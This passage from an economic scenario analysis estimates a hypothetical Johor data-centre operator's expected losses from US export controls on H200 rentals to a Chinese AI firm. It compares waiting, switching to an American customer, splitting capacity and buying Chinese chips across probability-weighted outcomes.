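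For a rough estimate, suppose the chance of a blockade in 2027 is 2% and would rise to 2.5% if the truce collapsed. The truce has a 20% chance of lapsing in January, so that possibility adds only 0.1 percentage points (0.2 × 0.5) to the risk. A data-centre operator may want to insure against a blockade, but it would have nearly the same reason to do so if the talks succeeded.

### A Malaysian operator's exposure

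Suppose an operator in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, owns 8,000 H200s. It rents 4,000 to a Chinese AI company, more than five times the threshold, and 4,000 to other customers. It has another 4,000 on order. Each chip earns about $2 an hour, or $1,500 a month, so each block of 4,000 brings in $6 million a month. If all went to plan, the operator would earn $216 million in the 12 months from 17 February 2027. Its expected loss is the sum, over all outcomes, of:

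probability × monthly revenue at risk × months lost

The probabilities and delays below are judgements. "Loosening" means BIS lets the Chinese contract continue, either after a bargain with Beijing or through an ordinary licence. "Steady enforcement" means BIS refuses, and the operator has to find new customers. "Escalation" means Washington also delays most chips bound for Malaysia.

| Outcome | Probability | Loss on the Chinese contract | Loss from late chips | Total loss | Probability × loss |
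|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening | 25% | None | $6m × 1 month | $6m | $1.5m |
| Steady enforcement | 60% | $6m × 4 months | $6m × 3 months | $42m | $25.2m |
| Escalation | 15% | $6m × 6 months | $6m × 10 months | $96m | $14.4m |

The expected loss is about $41 million, or 19% of planned revenue. The same method gives an expected delay in the operator's chip supply of 0.25 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.55 months. If 4,000 chips were delayed that long, the operator would lose about as much computing as 1,200 chips could do in a year.

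The operator could reduce this loss in several ways.

- **Switch.** It ends the Chinese contract early and rents both that block and the new chips to an American company, which qualifies for the exemption. The customer demands a discount of $2 million a month, and the changeover leaves one block empty for a month. In an escalation, the new chips still come two months late.
- **Split.** It rents only the new chips to the American company, at a discount of $1 million a month, and applies for a licence to keep the Chinese customer. Separate networks cost $3 million.
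- **Chinese chips.** It replaces its new Nvidia order with Chinese chips that earn half as much, and still applies for a licence for the existing contract.

| Choice | Loosening | Steady enforcement | Escalation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and apply for licences | $6m | $42m | $96m | $41m |
| Switch | $30m | $30m | $42m | $32m |
| Split | $15m | $39m | $63m | $37m |
| Chinese chips | $36m | $60m | $72m | $56m |

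Switching is the best choice at these probabilities, but if Washington loosened the rule, the operator would have lost $30 million when it could have lost $6 million. The best choice for other probabilities is as follows.

| Chance of escalation | Switch if the chance of loosening is | Split if it is | Wait if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Below 39% | Never | Above 39% |
| 15% | Below 45% | 45–62% | Above 62% |
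| 30% | Below 52% | Above 52% | Never |

Switching to an American customer is better for an operator than using Chinese chips in every outcome. Chinese chips make sense only for an operator that cannot find an American customer and expects escalation. If there is a 25% chance that export controls loosen, using Chinese chips is better than waiting only if the chance of escalation is above 50%, and that ignores the risk of American penalties for using them.

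The size of the discount is the assumption most worth checking. Switching to an American customer is better than waiting if the discount is below about 23%. Because chips are scarce, the customer may accept a much smaller discount, but many operators in Johor will be looking for American customers before the same February deadline, which could push the discount up.

Whether the truce survives its 10 January deadline affects the size of the operator's expected loss but not its choice. Suppose the chance of escalation is 11% if the truce survives and 31% if it lapses (the weighted average is the 15% used above), and that a lapse cuts the chance of loosening to 15%. If the truce lapsed, the expected loss would rise to $53 million from waiting but only to $34 million from switching. If it survived, the expected loss would be about $38 million from waiting and $31 million from switching. Switching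 loses less in both cases, so the operator should start looking for an American customer now.
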